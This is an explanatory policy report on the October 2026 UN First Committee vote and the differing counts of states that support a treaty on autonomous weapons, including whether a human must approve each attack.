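The Assembly's votes so far have supported the CCW talks without replacing them. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling on CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly votes separately on such resolutions.

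In the same committee a year earlier, a resolution on autonomous weapons received 156 votes in favour, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. Russia and the United States also opposed that resolution. Seven more states voted in favour in 2026, but more states took part, so the share in favour was about 92 per cent both times.

A resolution of this kind is not binding, which makes it easy to support. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, the six countries that the Guardian described as resisting a new law in November, were not among the five that voted against the call to negotiate. Each of them must have voted for it, abstained or missed the vote.

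### Support for a treaty and support for the rule

The figures that campaigners and journalists quote measure different things.

| Measure | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee vote, October 2026 | 163 | Moving to negotiations on an instrument |
| Count by Stop Killer Robots, November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| ICRC count, before the conference | More than 70 | Starting negotiations on a legal instrument |
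| Joint statement, October 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate |
| One-year deadline, November 2026 | About 12 | A draft protocol by the end of 2027 |

Fewer states back the more specific commitments. Even the 98 states in the broadest count are not consistently described as supporters. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, counts them all as supporters, but Jurist describes the same states as supporting or *open to* negotiating one. A government that is open to talks may be waiting to see what its allies do.

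Nobody appears to have counted the governments that would require a person to approve each attack, though news reports can give the impression that somebody has. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries favour talks on a ban on weapons that can kill "without a human giving the final order to fire". Read literally, such a ban would be close to requiring human approval for each attack. But the seven-state proposal did not specify any prohibitions, and the drafts with most support in the CCW would let some weapons strike without a final human order. Individual countries among the 98 may want anything from a ban on weapons that target people to a binding version of rules they already accept.

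The votes are good evidence that a conference able to decide by majority would produce some treaty, but they give little indication of whether it would include the rule requiring a human decision for each attack. A state that favours the rule might do best to propose it as an amendment at such a conference, perhaps limited to strikes on people or in towns, where more governments already share the concern. In the CCW, a single objection could block even this limited version.

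A treaty that the main users of autonomous weapons refused to join would not bind them, though it might still affect what they do. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. The last American maker of cluster munitions stopped production in 2016, partly because the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and Russia, which has not joined the treaties banning them, has used both heavily in that war. Governments seem to have followed these norms most closely when they could do without the weapons.

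Outsiders might have the most influence over the per-engagement rule as customers. Most countries buy their drones abroad, and if enough of them would buy only models with a human approval step, manufacturers would have a reason to build one in. Manufacturers could still sell the same drones to an army that switched the step off.
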